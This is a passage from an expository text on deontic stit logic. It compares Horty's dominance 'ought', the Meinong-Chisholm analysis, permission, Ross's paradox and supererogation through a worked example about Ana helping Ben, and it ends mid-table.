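Ana has a duty here because her optimal actions have something worthwhile in common. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe a moment at which two of an agent's three actions are optimal but no formula holds on all the histories in both, and they conclude that the agent has no obligations at that moment. Strictly speaking, the agent still ought to see to whatever is settled, as every agent always ought to on this account. Carl is in a similar position in our example. Paying the bill is better if Ana brings food, and buying groceries is better if she gives money, so both of his actions are optimal. Together they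 contain every history, so he ought to see to only what is settled anyway.

In the rescue from the collapsed house, nobody but Ana has a choice, so there is only one state. Digging may lead to an outcome with value 10 or 0, and passing food and water leads to one with value 5. Neither action dominates the other, so Ana is neither required nor forbidden to dig. If she could also walk away and leave Ben to die, an outcome with value 0, both ways of helping would dominate walking away, and she would have a duty to do one or the other.

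### When the other person has already chosen

What Ana ought to do depends on whether Carl chooses at the same moment as she does or has already chosen. Suppose he paid the bill an hour ago. Then only h1, h3 and h5 are still open, and there is only one state. Bringing food is worth 10, giving money 4 and doing nothing 0. Ana therefore ought to bring food, even if she doesn't know what Carl did.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen discuss a puzzle of Horty's with the same structure. Someone has placed a coin on a table and hidden it from the agent. A correct bet on which side is up wins 10 euros, a wrong bet wins nothing, and an agent who doesn't bet gets 5. Betting on heads dominates the alternatives if the coin lies heads up, and betting on tails does if it lies tails up. Either way the agent ought to bet, and the agent can work this out without seeing the coin. But an agent who bets without knowing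 how the coin lies may well end up with nothing.

They respond by treating ⊙ as an objective "ought", which depends on the facts and not on what the agent knows, and by adding a subjective one beside it. That seems the right way to understand ⊙. It depends on everything that is already settled, including what Ana can't find out, but not on which of the remaining histories will come about. This can be odd for someone deciding how to help, because she would have to know what others have already done to work out her duty, but she is not expected to guess what they are doing now.

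### Infinitely many choices

If there are infinitely many choices, there may be no optimal action. "Every optimal action guarantees A" is then trivially true for any A, so under the simple truth condition the agent would have a duty to see to everything, including contradictions.

Horty's general condition avoids this. Ana ought to see to it that A when, for every action K that doesn't guarantee A, there is an action K′ such that:

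- K′ dominates K
- K′ guarantees A
- Every action K″ with K′ ≼ K″ also guarantees A.

In other words, Ana can always improve on an action that fails to guarantee A by choosing one that does, and no further improvement takes her back to an action that doesn't. With finitely many choices, this is equivalent to the simple condition.

Murakami (2007), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*, gives an example in which a single agent chooses a natural number, and choosing n has value n. Every choice is worse than the next one up, so none is optimal. Even so, the agent ought to choose a number greater than 2, because choosing 3 dominates choosing 0, 1 or 2, and every choice at least as good as 3 is also greater than 2.

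But the agent has no duty to choose an even number. For any odd number, there are better even numbers, but each of them has a still better odd number just above it, so the third clause fails. The agent has no duty to choose an odd number either.

By the same reasoning, the agent ought to choose a number greater than 1,000, one greater than a million, and so on for every number. The agent can fulfil any finite number of these duties at once but can't fulfil all of them, since no number is greater than every number. This seems acceptable when the agent could have done better whatever they chose.

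### The logic of ⊙

Bentzen proves the main principles for finitely many choices:

- If A is a theorem, so is ⊙[Ana cstit: A].
- ⊙[Ana cstit: A → B] → (⊙[Ana cstit: A] → ⊙[Ana cstit: B])
- ¬(⊙[Ana cstit: A] ∧ ⊙[Ana cstit: ¬A])
- ⊙[Ana cstit: A] → ◇[Ana cstit: A]

The first two make ⊙ a normal operator, like the one in standard deontic logic. They hold because ⊙A requires A to be true throughout a fixed set of histories, those in the optimal actions. If A and A → B are both true throughout that set, B is too. Ana's duties therefore include all their logical consequences.

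The third principle excludes conflicts of duty. At least one action is optimal and contains at least one history, and A and ¬A can't both be true on the same history. The fourth is a version of "ought" implies "can". If every optimal action guarantees A, Ana can see to it that A by choosing any of them.

Duties of different agents can't conflict either, as McNamara notes in *Agency and Deontic Logic, by John F. Horty*. Suppose that Ana ought to see to it that Ben stays in his flat, while Carl ought to see to it that he leaves. Each must then have an optimal action that guarantees the required result. By the independence of agents, those two actions share a history, on which Ben would both stay and leave. So at most one of them can have such a duty. Such conflicts are familiar from ordinary life, where two people can make incompatible promises. The logic excludes them because "ought" implies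 "can", and "can" means being able to guarantee the result whatever the other person does.

⊙ inherits the oddity of cstit that people count as seeing to what is settled. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas keep cstit but allow dstit inside the obligation:

⊙[Ana cstit: [Ana dstit: A]]

This is true only if every optimal action guarantees A and A isn't already settled. We can therefore separate Ana's real duty to help Ben from her empty duty to see to it that the past was as it was, while keeping the simpler logic for ⊙.

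### How ⊙ relates to "it ought to be"

The rescue shows that O[Ana cstit: A] can be true while ⊙[Ana cstit: A] is false. Bentzen gives another example, in which two friends who can't communicate must each decide whether to go into town. The result is worth 3 if both go, 2 if both stay at home, and 1 if only one goes. It ought to be that the first friend goes, since she goes on the only best history. But she has no dominance duty to go, because staying at home is better if the other friend stays at home.

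The Meinong-Chisholm analysis can also require too little of people who could help, whereas in the gambling problem it requires too much. When Ana's help may turn out to be superfluous, there are three best histories, all worth 10. Ana helps on two of them. On the third she stays at home and Carl comes, so it is false that it ought to be that Ana helps. The Meinong-Chisholm analysis therefore gives her no duty to help, although Ben will be in trouble if Carl stays away. On the dominance account she does have a duty to help, because helping is never worse and may be much better. I think this is a stronger point in favour of ⊙ than the gambling problem is, at least where the helper loses nothing by helping.

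So neither operator implies the other, but they can't contradict each other if there are finitely many choices and at least one best history. If a best history belongs to an action that isn't optimal, some optimal action dominates that action and must do at least as well in the same state, so the optimal action contains a best history too. Ana therefore acts optimally on at least one best history. If she ought to see to it that A, then A is true on that history, so it can't be the case that ¬A ought to be.

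### Murakami's axioms

A logic also needs a way to derive its valid formulas, the ones that are true in every model. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen credit Murakami with axiomatizing Horty's "ought to do". Murakami simplifies the semantics by leaving out the tree and keeping only a set of possible worlds, a partition for each agent and a value for each world. This amounts to looking at a single moment.

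Her language allows ⊙ only in front of a formula about what an agent sees to. "It is obligatory that it rains" isn't a formula, because she thinks that duty makes sense only in connection with action. She uses standard axioms for necessity, for each agent's seeing to it, and for ⊙. She adds a scheme for the independence of agents and axioms that connect these operators.

She reports that the system is complete, meaning that every valid formula is derivable from the axioms. It is also decidable, so a mechanical procedure can determine whether any formula is valid. Her completeness proof also shows, surprisingly, that every consistent formula is true in some finite model in which all the values are 0 or 1. The construction relies on the independence of agents.

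To see how this is possible in our example, we can replace each 10 with 1 and each 4 with 0. Bringing food is then worth 1 if Carl pays the bill and 0 if he buys groceries, giving money is worth 0 and 1, and doing nothing is worth 0 in both states. K1 and K2 are still incomparable and still dominate K3, so all of Ana's duties stay the same. We could also give the value 1 to all four histories on which Ben gets by. K1 and K2 would then be equally good instead of incomparable, but Ana's duties would still be the same. These are different views about how much middling help is worth, but no ⊙-formula distinguishes between them.

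Murakami also finds that the same axioms fit values that differ from agent to agent. This is less surprising given that Ana's duties depend only on the ranking of her own actions. The principle that duties of different agents can't conflict also relied on independence, not on shared values. Horty intended the values to represent the overall good, but the same logical laws would hold for two egoists, each with a private ranking.

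We therefore can't tell from the valid formulas whether there are many values or only two, or whether agents share them or each have their own. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) starts from models without values, in which a relation picks out what is ideal for each agent, and transforms them into models with values while preserving the truth of every formula. Someone who rejects utilitarianism can thus accept the logic of ⊙. But the logic can't help to settle how good an outcome is, or for whom, because those judgements go into the model before anyone derives a duty from it.

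The choice between two values and many matters more once we consider several moments. According to *Session 10*, values of 0 and 1 have to change from one moment to the next, but if there are more than two values, they can stay the same throughout the tree. If only the histories on which Anne flies to her aunt have the value 1, then all the histories that remain once she stays at home have the value 0. Calling is then no better than not calling, and we would have to reassign the values to get the duty to call. With more than two values, calling can be second best from the start.

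### A set that is not as good as itself

McNamara points out the odd result that, under the ordering the construction starts from, a set of histories with unequal values is not as good as itself. Take a set with two histories, worth 1 and 0. For this set to be at least as good as itself, every value in it would have to be at least as high as every other, but 0 is lower than 1. An action that leaves open histories of unequal value within one state also fails to be as good as itself. McNamara asks whether the openness of the future really implies that some actions are not as good as themselves.

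The oddity comes mostly from the words "as good as". The ordering captures something closer to "sure to turn out at least as well as". If Ana could dig for Ben on two occasions, the second attempt would not be sure to turn out at least as well as the first.

It also doesn't affect which actions are optimal. Whether an action is optimal depends on whether a different action dominates it, and no action dominates itself, so the optimal actions would be the same if we stipulated that every action is as good as itself.

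But the test behind the oddity does cause trouble when we compare different actions. Suppose that before digging, Ana can pass Ben a painkiller. Digging with the painkiller leads to 11 or 1, and digging without it leads to 10 or 0. The painkiller makes things slightly better whether or not the roof holds, yet neither action dominates the other, because 1 is less than 10, so on the dominance account Ana has no duty to pass it to him.

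If Carl's simultaneous choice decided whether the roof held, there would be two states, and digging with the painkiller would be better than digging without it in both, so sure-thing reasoning would rule out digging without it. But in McNamara's description of the models, the only states are the choices of other agents. When chance decides whether the roof holds, both outcomes belong to the same state, and the account again allows the misleading comparison that the states were supposed to remove.

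## A duty that can be met in several ways

When h1 and h4 are each worth 10, both accounts imply that Ana ought to bring food or give money and may choose which. Lowering h4 slightly made the accounts differ, and so does raising h1, where she brings food and Carl pays the bill, from 10 to 11.

| | S1: Carl pays the bill | S2: Carl buys groceries |
|---|---|---|
| **K1: Ana brings food** | 11 | 4 |
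| **K2: Ana gives money** | 4 | 10 |
| **K3: Ana does nothing** | 0 | 0 |

The Meinong-Chisholm analysis again requires Ana to bring food. It also forbids her to give money, because h1 is now the only best history and her choice on h1 guarantees that she doesn't. Giving money used to be an acceptable way to help, and none of its possible results has changed.

On the dominance account, food and money are both still optimal, so Ana's duties stay the same. This is the clearest advantage of ⊙ over the older operator for duties that can be met in several ways.

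A defender of the older operator could reply that 11 is hardly better than 10, so we should count every history worth at least 10 as good enough. That would restore Ana's choice. But if Ben happened to do well on even one history where Ana did nothing, she would no longer have a duty to help, because "Ana helps" would be false on a history that counts.

Neither account factors in how likely Carl is to pay the bill. Food has the higher expected value if the chance is above 6/13 (about 46%), and money does if it is below that. If Carl will almost certainly buy groceries, forbidding money is badly wrong. Allowing either isn't very good advice, but it at least leaves Ana free to choose money.

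### Leaving the choice to a charity

Ana could also give to a charity that will send Ben either food or money, with the charity deciding which. Let F be "Ana's help reaches Ben as food" and M "Ana's help reaches Ben as money". Her donation guarantees F ∨ M but neither F nor M, so although the following implication is valid, its converse is not:

([Ana cstit: F] ∨ [Ana cstit: M]) → [Ana cstit: F ∨ M]

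So there are two duties that someone might express by saying that Ana ought to give food or money:

- ⊙[Ana cstit: F ∨ M]
- ⊙[Ana cstit: [Ana cstit: F] ∨ [Ana cstit: M]]

If Ana only has to make sure that Ben gets one or the other, the first formula represents her duty, and a donation fulfils it. The second formula requires Ana herself to determine which kind of help Ben gets, so a donation would violate it.

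Whether she has this more demanding duty depends on how good the charity is. The table goes back to the original values and adds two charities. One sends whatever it has in stock, and the other always finds out what Carl has done and sends what Ben still lacks.

| | S1: Carl pays the bill | S2: Carl buys groceries |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana brings food** | 10 | 4 |
| **Ana gives money** | 4 | 10 |
| **Ana gives to the stockroom charity** | 10 or 4 | 4 or 10 |
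| **Ana gives to the careful charity** | 10 | 10 |

Suppose that only the stockroom charity exists. Giving to it is optimal because it might lead to 10 in the state where food leads to 4, and it might also lead to 10 in the state where money leads to 4. Ana then has the less demanding duty but not the more demanding one. This would still be true if the charity's costs reduced every result by 1.

If the careful charity exists, giving to it dominates Ana's other options, so she ought to give to it. She still ought to see to it that Ben gets food or money from her, but she now ought to let somebody else choose which.

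Ability works in the same way. If Ana is abroad and can help only through a charity, she can see to F ∨ M but can't see to either part. In English, "Ana can give Ben food or money" suggests she can do each. Standard stit logic doesn't support that inference, so we have to state each ability separately. *A Semantic Account of Free Choice for Ability ‘can’ in STIT Logic* modifies the logic to account for the inference.

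### Latitude as a formula

To say that Ana has a duty to help but may choose how, we might start with these conditions:

- ⊙[Ana cstit: F ∨ M]
- ◇[Ana cstit: F] ∧ ◇[Ana cstit: M]
- ¬⊙[Ana cstit: ¬F] ∧ ¬⊙[Ana cstit: ¬M]

Ana ought to see to "food or money", she is able to see to each, and neither is forbidden. These conditions hold in the original example, but they also hold when the careful charity exists. In that case, her only optimal action is to donate. Her donation may reach Ben as food or as money, so she has no duty to prevent either, but she isn't free to bring him food herself.

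The trouble is that "not forbidden" is ambiguous. Shi (2024), in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, distinguishes actions that ensure an outcome from actions that only admit of it. In Shi's example, a new factory will share a river with an older one, which can discharge up to 60 grams of a pollutant a day. More than 100 grams a day in total kills the fish. If the new factory discharges 20 grams, it ensures that the fish survive. If it discharges 60 grams, it only admits of their survival, because they will die if the older factory discharges more than 40. "You may discharge any amount as long as the fish survive" could therefore limit the new factory to 40 grams or to 100.

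The last condition on our list requires only that some optimal action admits of F and some optimal action admits of M. For latitude we need optimal actions that ensure them. Van De Putte, in *Free choice permission in STIT*, defines a suitable notion of permission. Ana is permitted to see to A, written P_Ana A, when at least one of her optimal actions guarantees A. In terms of ⊙:

P_Ana A if and only if ¬⊙[Ana cstit: ¬[Ana cstit: A]]

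So she has no duty to see to it that she doesn't see to A. The extra agency operator excludes the case of the careful charity, because donating guarantees neither food nor money.

One gap remains. Suppose that Ana's only optimal action is to bring both food and money. She is then permitted to see to each, but she has no choice between them. Van De Putte deals with such cases by defining a free choice between two things as permission to see to either one without the other. If we add the duty to help, we get a formula for latitude:

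⊙[Ana cstit: F ∨ M] ∧ P_Ana(F ∧ ¬M) ∧ P_Ana(M ∧ ¬F)

The first part makes helping a duty. Without it, Ana might be free to give food, give money, or do nothing. The other two parts imply that she can provide each kind of help, so we no longer need a separate condition for ability. They also imply that neither food nor money is obligatory, since for each one, some optimal action guarantees that she doesn't give it. She may still be free to give both.

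Standard deontic logic can express part of this. O(F ∨ M) ∧ ¬O¬F ∧ ¬O¬M means that it ought to be that Ben gets food or money, and that neither is forbidden. But the formula can't express that the duty is Ana's or that she can fulfil it either way. It also can't distinguish seeing to "food or money" from seeing to one of them.

Adding operators for agency and possibility to standard deontic logic fills these gaps but still doesn't give us the right notion of permission. Ana would be permitted to see to food if she does so in at least one acceptable outcome. Van De Putte gives a counterexample. Two people can each take an apple from a basket, and it is acceptable for one apple to be taken but not both. In one acceptable outcome, only the first person takes an apple. The first person still isn't free to take one, because the second may take one at the same moment. On the dominance account,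 leaving the apple is never worse than taking it and sometimes better.

The careful charity gives the same result for Ana. On one of the best histories, she brings food and Carl pays the bill, so bringing food would count as permitted. On the dominance account, it isn't permitted, because donating is just as good if Carl pays the bill and better if he doesn't.

Being permitted to choose is also different from being permitted to have the choice. In another of Van De Putte's examples, a man is allowed to carry a loaded gun in the street and meets an innocent stranger. He is permitted to be in a position where he could kill the stranger or not, but he isn't permitted to choose freely between the two.

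Two people can never both have a free choice between the same two outcomes. If Ana can guarantee that Ben gets food and no money, by the independence of agents Carl can't guarantee that Ben gets money and no food. But each can have a free choice about their own contribution, which is why F and M refer specifically to Ana's help.

### Ross's paradox

The first part of the latitude formula is true even when Ana has no choice, so it is not enough by itself. Suppose Carl paid the bill an hour ago, so Ana ought to bring food. Since her duties include all their logical consequences, she also ought to see to it that she brings food or gives money. By the same reasoning, she ought to see to it that she brings Ben food or robs him.

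This is Ross's letter paradox applied to helping. McNamara explains that the conclusion is odd because it looks like an obligation that someone could fulfil by burning the letter. Worse, someone who doesn't post the letter seems to violate the obligation by also failing to burn it.

The inference is valid for ⊙ with cstit. It is less troubling than it seems, because if Ana robs Ben and doesn't feed him, she still violates her duty to bring food. The latitude formula also distinguishes the two kinds of "or". With R for "Ana robs Ben", ⊙[Ana cstit: F ∨ R] is true, but P_Ana(R ∧ ¬F) is false, because none of her optimal actions is a robbery. However, this reply doesn't explain why the English sentence sounds wrong.

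Murakami reports the claim that stit logic avoids the paradox by requiring a real choice. That requirement is the second condition of dstit. Bentzen tests the idea by replacing cstit with dstit in the obligation, so that Ana has no duty to see to what is already settled.

This does block the inference if feeding Ben and robbing him are Ana's only options. "Ana feeds Ben or robs him" is then settled, so she can't d-see to it and has no duty to. But suppose she can also do nothing. She neither feeds nor robs Ben on that history, so the "or" sentence is no longer settled, and every optimal action still guarantees it. In general:

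(⊙[Ana dstit: F] ∧ ◇(¬F ∧ ¬R)) → ⊙[Ana dstit: F ∨ R]

Bentzen credits this argument to Frank Veltman and notes that it also defeats an earlier solution based on the achievement stit, an operator for what an agent has brought about by an earlier choice. Dstit blocks the inference only when the conclusion would have been trivial. People who could help can nearly always do nothing instead, so dstit hardly solves the problem for duties to help.

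Murakami reaches a similar result by adding the principle that "ought" implies ability. If we assume that the agent can carry out the command "post the letter or burn it", the paradox returns in what she calls a strengthened version. Bentzen's principle requires only that F ∨ R not be settled, and it isn't settled if Ana is able to d-see to it. The argument depends on what we mean by ability, since an interpretation that required only that F ∨ R be possible wouldn't bring the paradox back. Van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, investigates ten interpretations of "ought implies can".

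Murakami's own proposal is stricter than dstit. It requires the agent's choice to coincide with what the sentence specifies, not just that the sentence could have been false. In our main example, "Ana brings food" meets this requirement because it is true on exactly the histories in K1, but "Ana brings food or robs Ben" does not, because it covers two different choices. Murakami calls the resulting system a modal logic of partitions and reports that it is axiomatizable and decidable, though she adds that it needs philosophical examination.

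Taken literally, the proposal is too strict for duties to help. "Ana brings food or gives money" also covers two choices, K1 and K2, so Ana could no longer have a duty to see to it. For the same reason, she could not have a duty to see to it that Ben gets by. The proposal solves Ross's paradox by ruling out every duty that leaves Ana a choice of means, including the ones we want to represent.

### "You may give food or money"

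If someone tells Ana that she may give Ben food or money, she will naturally conclude that she may give him food and that she may give him money. Philosophers call this free choice permission. In McNamara's example, a guest is told that he may sleep on the sofa-bed or the guest-room bed, and he concludes that each bed is available.

Standard deontic logic doesn't validate this inference, and we can't simply add it. Let PA, "it is permitted that A", be short for ¬O¬A. If Ana may bring food, standard deontic logic implies that she may bring food or rob Ben:

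PF → P(F ∨ R)

With the free choice inference, P(F ∨ R) implies PR, so she may rob him. The same reasoning shows that if anything is permitted, everything is. It follows that nothing is obligatory, since anything obligatory is permitted, and so its opposite would be permitted too.

Bentzen sets out a similar chain of reasoning that starts from an obligation:

1. You must send the letter.
2. You must send it or burn it.
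3. You may send it or burn it.
4. You may send it and you may burn it.
5. You may burn it.

One step must be rejected. Logicians usually reject the step to line 4, but Bentzen thinks the problem is the step to line 2, which is Ross's paradox. He also rejects the common explanation that line 2 is true and merely less informative than line 1. An employer who tells an employee that she may work through July, when in fact she may work or go on holiday, tells the truth but hides something important about her rights. Adding an alternative makes a permission more informative, whereas it makes an ordinary statement of fact less informative. Bentzen develops a logic of kinds of action in which Ross's inference is invalid and the free choice inference is valid.

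Van De Putte instead represents free choice by two separate permissions, as in the latitude formula, and doesn't try to derive them from a permitted "or" sentence. One reason is that such sentences don't always express a free choice. "You may take an apple or a pear, but ask the waiter which" suggests the speaker doesn't know the rules. And "you may not take an apple or a pear" usually means both are forbidden, whereas denying a free choice would only mean that at least one is forbidden.

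Van De Putte also gives a logical reason, taken from Sven Ove Hansson. "Ana brings food or she doesn't" is logically equivalent to "Ana robs Ben or she doesn't", because both are always true. Most deontic logics let us replace a sentence with an equivalent one, so if the first is permitted, the second is too. If a permitted "or" sentence always gave a free choice, Ana's freedom to bring food or not would imply that she may rob Ben. Writing the two permissions separately avoids this. Bentzen is impatient with this move, which he thinks logicians often use to dismiss a real feature of language as a pseudo-problem. He has a point about English, but the separate permissions represent Ana's situation correctly.

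### Weak and strong permission

Another response to the puzzle distinguishes two kinds of permission. In the usual sense, something is weakly permitted if it isn't forbidden. Following Van De Putte, we can say that Ana has weak permission to see to A if some optimal action guarantees A, and strong permission if every action that guarantees A is optimal.

Suppose Ana has some fresh food and some spoiled food. Bringing the spoiled food is worth 0 in both states, and robbing Ben is worth −5. The other values are unchanged, so her optimal actions are bringing fresh food and giving money.

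| Sentence | Weak permission? | Strong permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana brings fresh food | Yes | Yes |
| Ana brings food | Yes | No |
| Ana brings food or gives money | Yes | No |
| Ana robs Ben | No | No |
| Ben gets the best result | No | Yes |

Ana has weak permission to bring food because one way of doing so is optimal. She lacks strong permission because she could bring the spoiled food. The last row is odd because none of her actions guarantees the best result, which makes it trivially true that every action that guarantees it is optimal.

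Shi explains that the two kinds of permission support inferences in opposite directions. If A implies B, weak permission for A gives weak permission for B, while strong permission for B gives strong permission for A. Strong permission for "food or money" therefore gives strong permission for each, which is the free choice inference. Strong permission also avoids the permission version of Ross's paradox, since strong permission to bring food doesn't give strong permission to "bring food or rob Ben".

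Strong permission also has consequences we don't want. If Ana has strong permission to bring fresh food, she has strong permission to bring fresh food and rob Ben. So if she could do both at once, she would have no strong permission to bring fresh food. Bentzen gives a similar example in which permission to eat leads to permission to eat and hit the waiter. He also objects that, with strong permission, "you may invite Beth and Smilla" doesn't imply "you may invite Beth". This makes sense if we read "may" as "it is safe to", since it can be safe to jump from a plane with a parachute without being safe to jump from a plane. But that isn't what we normally mean by permission.

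Several authors have tried to keep strong permission without these consequences. Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa, in *Free choice and contextually permitted actions*, add an operator for performing a given action and nothing else, which would separate bringing food from bringing food during a robbery. Asher and Bonevac (2005), in *Free choice permission is strong permission*, treat free choice inferences as defeasible, so further information can defeat them. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) proposes that we may infer strong permission for A from strong permission for "A or B" only if A is also weakly permitted. Even if a badly drafted rule gave Ana strong permission to "bring food or rob Ben", she couldn't infer that she may rob him, because robbing him isn't weakly permitted.

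Van De Putte argues that a free choice doesn't require strong permission. Suppose that anyone who takes a piece of fruit must also take a napkin. It would be wrong for Jane to take an apple without a napkin, but she is still free to choose between an apple and a pear. Similarly, Ana can still choose between food and money even though some of the food in her kitchen is spoiled. If she chooses food, she has to bring the fresh food. Conversely, if Ana has strong permission to provide each kind of help without the other, and is able to do so, then she has a free choice between them.

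Combining weak and strong permission with ensuring and admitting gives four kinds of permission, and Shi shows that none can be defined from the other three. Weak permission to ensure is the right kind for the latitude in a duty to help, because Ana needs an acceptable way of providing each kind of help, even if there are unacceptable ways too. But this permission doesn't specify which ways are acceptable, so if Ana can't tell fresh food from spoiled, she may know that she is permitted to bring food and still not know which food to bring.

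## How much help is owed, and when

On the dominance account, Ana may choose between food and money as long as neither dominates the other. She loses that choice once food becomes good enough. Suppose she cooks meals that keep, so that bringing food is worth 11 if Carl pays Ben's bill and still worth 10 if Carl buys groceries.

| | S1: Carl pays the bill | S2: Carl buys groceries |
|---|---|---|
| **K1: Ana brings food** | 11 | 10 |
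| **K2: Ana gives money** | 4 | 10 |
| **K3: Ana does nothing** | 0 | 0 |

Food is better than money if Carl pays the bill and just as good if he buys groceries. It therefore dominates money and is Ana's only optimal action, so she ought to bring food and ought not to give money. Yet giving money helps Ben exactly as much as it did in the original example, where she was free to give it, and it is still enough for him to get by.

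On this account, Ana may choose between two ways of helping only if they are equally good or incomparable. That leaves little room for the latitude to do more or less that Kant stressed. Suppose Ana can give Ben 10, 20 or 50 euros, and a larger gift always does him more good, whatever Carl does. Giving 50 dominates the other gifts, so she ought to give 50. If we subtract what each gift costs her, 20 might come out best instead, but then she would be forbidden to give 50 as well as 10.

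Sometimes there is no best amount to give. McNamara retells Blake Barley's example of a dial that someone can turn to any number from 0 to 1. Both 0 and 1 bring disaster, and between them a higher number is always better. If the number is the share of her wealth that Ana gives away, then for every share short of everything, she ought to give more than that share. She also ought not to give everything, so she can't fulfil all her duties, as in Murakami's example of choosing a number.

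### Going beyond duty

Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good and goes beyond what duty requires. McNamara's example is volunteering for a burdensome or risky task when others are equally qualified and nobody in particular has to do it. Such acts are neither obligatory nor forbidden, but, as J. O. Urmson pointed out in 1958, they are not morally indifferent either.

To go beyond her duty, Ana needs at least two permitted actions, one better than the other. On the dominance account, her permitted actions are the optimal ones, and no optimal action dominates another. So if "better" means "dominates", she can never go beyond her duty. In the example above, she does only her duty if she brings food, and she does wrong if she gives money, which is a harsh verdict on someone who has just paid a hungry man's bill.

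A defender could reply that ⊙ expresses "ought" and not "must". McNamara observes that we can say "Although you can skip the meeting, you ought to attend". This is a contradiction in standard deontic logic, where "you can skip it" means that it is false that you ought to attend. McNamara argues that "can", in the sense of permission, means only that it is false that you must attend. If he is right, ⊙ correctly implies that Ana ought to bring food, although she may give money instead.

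This is probably the most charitable reading of ⊙. But ⊙ then no longer expresses Ana's duty, and permission as we defined it from ⊙ no longer captures what she may do. We still need an operator for what she must do.

### Acceptable or not

One way to restore Ana's choice is to give each history only one of two values, 1 (acceptable) if Ben gets by and 0 (unacceptable) if he doesn't. Food and money are then equally good, so Ana ought to give one or the other and may choose which. The logic of ⊙ stays the same, by Murakami's result on values of 0 and 1. Ana ought to help even if Ben might get by without her, because helping still dominates doing nothing.

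The result depends on how much a history must be worth to be acceptable. If the minimum is 10, food is worth 1 in both states, while money is worth 0 if Carl pays the bill and 1 if he buys groceries. Food dominates money again, so Ana is no longer free to choose between them.

Even with the line in the right place, we can't express that food is better, because food and money now have the same value in every state. So we can no longer distinguish, in the model, between doing enough for Ben and doing more than enough.

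### Doing well enough

McNamara keeps that difference in a logic he calls "doing well enough". Every world has a set of acceptable alternatives, and at least one world is in that set. The acceptable worlds don't have to be equally good. A ranking orders them from best to worst, with ties allowed, and this gives several operators:

| Operator | Everyday reading | When it is true |
|---|---|---|
| OB A | A must be so | A holds in all acceptable worlds |
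| PE A | A may be so | A holds in at least one acceptable world |
| MA A | A ought to be so | A holds in all the highest-ranked acceptable worlds |
| MI A | The least one can do involves A | A holds in all the lowest-ranked acceptable worlds |
| SU A | A goes beyond duty | A holds in some acceptable world but in none of the lowest-ranked |
| PS A | A is permissible but not the best | A holds in some acceptable world but in none of the highest-ranked |
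| IN A | A is indifferent | At every level of the ranking, A holds in some worlds and fails in others |

McNamara illustrates the operators with a man who must contact someone on business by email, telephone or visit. Suppose more personal contact is morally better. Emailing is then the least he can do, and visiting is what he ought to do. Telephoning goes beyond duty but is less than the best. Whether he wears black socks is morally indifferent.

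"Must", "ought" and "the least one can do" each obey the laws of standard deontic logic, and two axioms connect them:

- OB A → (MI A ∧ MA A)
- (MI A ∨ MA A) → PE A

Anything Ana must do is part of both the least and the most she can do, and anything that is part of either is permissible. With these operators, every sentence falls into one of twelve classes, whereas the traditional scheme has only three, "obligatory", "optional" and "forbidden".

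To apply the logic to Ana, we can take the four histories on which Ben gets by as the acceptable worlds. The best is h1, worth 11, where she brings food and Carl pays the bill. The worst is h3, worth 4, where she gives money and Carl pays the bill. The other two are worth 10. McNamara suggests putting an agency operator inside the others to express what someone must or ought to do, which gives:

- OB[Ana cstit: she brings food or gives money]
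- MA[Ana cstit: she brings food]
- MI[Ana cstit: she gives money]
- SU[Ana cstit: she brings food]

So Ana must help, either by giving money or by bringing food, and she ought to bring food. Giving money is the least she can do, and bringing food goes beyond her duty. Neither ⊙ nor the two-valued marking could express these judgements together.

But MA, like the Meinong-Chisholm analysis, ranks whole histories and has the same problem with luck. In the earlier version of the example, where food was worth 11 or 4 and money 4 or 10, MA again implies that Ana ought to bring food.

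We can avoid this by applying McNamara's idea to actions. We call an action acceptable if it guarantees that Ben gets by, and rank the acceptable actions by dominance. Ana must do whatever all her acceptable actions guarantee. She ought to do whatever all the undominated ones guarantee. The least she can do is whatever is common to the acceptable actions that dominate no other acceptable action.

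If food is worth 11 or 10, it dominates money, and we get the same results as before. If food is worth 11 or 4 and money 4 or 10, neither dominates the other, so Ana must give one of them, and neither gift goes beyond her duty. This seems right, because choosing between two kinds of help is different from choosing how much to help. The results are also plausible for gifts of 10, 20 and 50 euros. If Ben needs at least 20 to get by, Ana must give 20 or 50, and giving 50 goes beyond her duty.

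The logic takes as given what makes an outcome acceptable, which is a question for ethics. If giving food is no more trouble for Ana than giving money, it isn't obvious that she may give Ben the less useful of the two. McNamara's example of a supererogatory act was burdensome or risky, but the ranking doesn't represent burden or risk to the agent.

The logic also doesn't rank unacceptable worlds, so it can't guide someone who has already done wrong. In Pigozzi and van der Torre's example, a man should not be robbed, but if he is, he should be helped. To represent this, we have to rank robbery followed by help above robbery without help, though both are unacceptable. Horty's values allow this ranking, just as they made Anne's call to her aunt second best.

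### Obligation as the avoidance of wrongdoing

An older stit account has no values at all. Bartha (1993), in *Conditional obligation, deontic paradoxes, and the logic of agency*, adapts an idea of Alan Ross Anderson's and adds a sentence to the language that means, roughly, "the agent does something wrong". Ana is obligated to see to it that A if it is settled that she does wrong unless she sees to it:

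□(¬[Ana dstit: A] → Wrong)

This is equivalent to □(¬Wrong → [Ana dstit: A]), which means that Ana sees to it that A on every history where she does nothing wrong. The definition therefore has the form of the Meinong-Chisholm analysis, with histories free of wrongdoing in place of the best histories.

Suppose Ana does wrong only if she does nothing for Ben. She is then obligated to bring food or give money but not obligated to do either one in particular, and she is permitted to do each, which restores her choice. But every history is either free of wrongdoing or not, so we again can't express that food is better than money. Bartha's account therefore handles supererogation no better than the two-valued marking does.

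It does differ from that marking in one useful way, because "wrong" describes Ana's conduct rather than how things turn out for Ben. Even if Ben gets by without her, we can still mark her doing nothing as wrong, so she still has a duty to help. But we have to know which conduct is wrong before we can apply the definition, whereas Horty derives Ana's duties from a separate judgement of how good the outcomes are.

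The two accounts also differ when Ana can't avoid wronging somebody. Say she has promised to help both Ben and Dora at the same hour but can help only one. If breaking either promise is wrong, it is settled that she does wrong. Bartha calls this a no-good-choice moment, and his definitions then make everything obligatory, everything forbidden and nothing permitted. He won't rule out such moments in advance, because he thinks obligations may really conflict.

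The dominance account is more helpful here. If helping either person is worth 5 and helping neither is worth 0, Ana ought to help one or the other. But this result doesn't reflect that she broke a promise to the person she didn't help.

### Help now or later

So far, Ana has had only one occasion to help. Suppose now that she can help Ben today, or wait until tomorrow and then choose whether to help him. Help is worth as much tomorrow as today, and nobody else's choices make any difference.

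| History | What Ana does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Now | She helps today | 10 |
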